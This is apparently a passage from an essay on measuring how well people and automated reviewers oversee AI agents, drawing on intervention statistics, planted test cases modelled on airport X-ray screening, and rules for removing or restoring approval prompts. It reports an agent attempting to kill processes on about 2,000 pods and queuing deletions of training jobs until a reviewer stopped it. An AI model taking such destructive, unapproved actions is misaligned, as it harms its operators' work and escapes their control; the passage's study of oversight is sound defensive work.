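Hiring twice as many workers might bring the error rate back to 0.5%, but the cars would still act on 100 wrong answers a year because they would be sending twice as many questions. To reduce that number to 80, the software would also have to reject 92% of wrong answers. Until then, the company could return to the old model or run fewer cars.

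The company can only notice the higher error rate if it checks enough answers. If it compares 4,000 recorded answers from before the update with 4,000 from after, it should find about 20 mistakes in the first set and about 40 in the second. With 400 answers in each set, it should find about two and four, a difference that could easily be chance.

### What a fall in interventions means

At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that its staff were giving the agent more autonomy and getting better results. That may be right, but the success rate doesn't measure how many dangerous actions went unnoticed.

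Suppose an agent attempts 20 dangerous actions a month and its user stops 10. The next year she stops only five a month. If the agent has improved and now attempts 10, she still stops half and misses five. If it still attempts 20, she stops a quarter and misses 15. The number of interventions is the same in both cases, but three times as many dangerous actions get through in the second.

To tell these apart, a company needs to know how many dangerous actions the agent attempts and what share of them people catch. It can estimate the number of attempts by having an independent reviewer examine a random sample of the agent's actions, including those that people approved. It can measure the share caught by planting dangerous actions.

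A rise in interventions is also hard to interpret. In Anthropic's data, experienced users let Claude run without manual approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, but 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, the most common reason, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruptions for these reasons are weak evidence of whether users would stop a dangerous deletion.

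### Planted test cases

Airports have long measured their security staff this way. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the image was planted. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners would otherwise rarely get such feedback, because real threats are rare.

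In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better in covert tests, but they caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than they caught of the planted images. Planted cases can therefore show who needs training or whether performance is falling, but a safety case should not use the catch rate for planted cases as the catch rate for real dangers.

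It takes many planted cases to compare individuals. *Reliability* here means the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability. Increasing the number of cases by a factor *k* changes the reliability from *r* to

*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

On average, the airport needed about 125 images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, and 481 for 0.9. If one approval prompt in 50 were a planted danger, a person would have to answer 6,250 prompts to see 125 of them. A programmer who answers 200 prompts a day would reach that number in about six weeks, but an owner who approves 10 large deletions a year never would. For rare approvals, a company has to rely on drills and combine the results of many people.

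Planting dangers may also directly improve reviewers' ability to detect real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a rare letter T among similar shapes. Adding trials with known targets helped the students find more of the real targets, with hardly any false alarms. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. By analogy, a programmer who often sees planted deletions might get better at spotting deletions but not at spotting a command that leaks passwords.

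The method has several drawbacks:

- Screeners get used to the images. As the airport's scores rose over the years, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled from 93 to 189, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise was real skill.
- Some images look artificial, which makes them easier to spot.
- A screener who learns that a bag contains no planted threat may wrongly assume that it contains no threat at all.
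- People can notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, but often left their own ratings unchanged. A test should therefore record whether the person refused the action.

Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A gun planted to test X-ray screeners avoids this problem because it doesn't make their machine look unreliable. A deletion request planted to test an approver does look like a mistake by the agent, so the software should reveal each test as soon as the person has answered. It should also ensure that approving a test can't run anything.

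### After a change or a near miss

After a model update, the company should repeat the tests with missing, late and false human input for every entry that depends on the model. After a change to the screen, it should repeat the trials with people. Asking users whether they like the new version isn't enough. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested an interface that spelled out an agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

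Each new version needs to be compared with the version in the original safety case as well as with its predecessor. Ten updates that each add 7% to the number of requests will almost double it, although no single update looks important.

In a *near miss*, one safeguard fails and another safeguard, or luck, prevents the harm. In a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes on about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated reviewer stopped it. Investigators should also find out why the agent's account could do this and which entry in the register was based on the assumption that it couldn't.

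The number of reported near misses is a poor measure of how many occur. People report some kinds of error more readily than others, and a rise may only mean that staff have become more candid. Some near misses can be counted without relying on reports. For example, if a programmer approves a command and the database refuses it, the log records a possible wrong approval.

### Removing an approval and bringing it back

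A company should have evidence for each of these points before it removes an approval:

- The approval serves only to catch errors, not to give consent.
- Somebody has measured what the approval catches, and the replacement catches at least as much, including most of what people caught.
- The remaining risk is acceptable with no credit for the person.
- The replacement has run alongside the approval on real work, with its decisions recorded while people still made the final choice.

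Anthropic makes a fairly good case for replacing routine prompts in Claude Code on the second point, since the automated reviewer blocked 96% of the dangerous commands that its testers refused. That supports removing routine prompts for coding, but not necessarily for other work.

Running the replacement alongside the current agent works best for frequent actions. If the shop's agent makes 50 live deletions a year and the replacement makes no mistakes on them, the replacement's true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. For rare actions, the company has to rely more on features it can inspect, such as tested backups and limited permissions.

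The approval should return when an indicator passes its limit, when the replacement stops working, or when the agent gets a new tool or access to new data that the tests didn't cover. It should also return after a near miss that a person would probably have caught. Claude Code returns to ordinary prompts after repeated blocks, which helps when an agent keeps attempting forbidden actions. But this can't detect an automated reviewer that has started to miss dangers, because such a reviewer blocks less, so the company needs to plant test cases for the automated reviewer too.

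A reinstated approval prompt doesn't protect against dangerous actions right away. After a year without approvals, reviewers may have lost touch with the details of the work, as Bainbridge would predict, and many will click "allow" out of habit. Until reviewers are again catching the dangers in planted cases, it is safer to block the action or remove the agent's access to live data.
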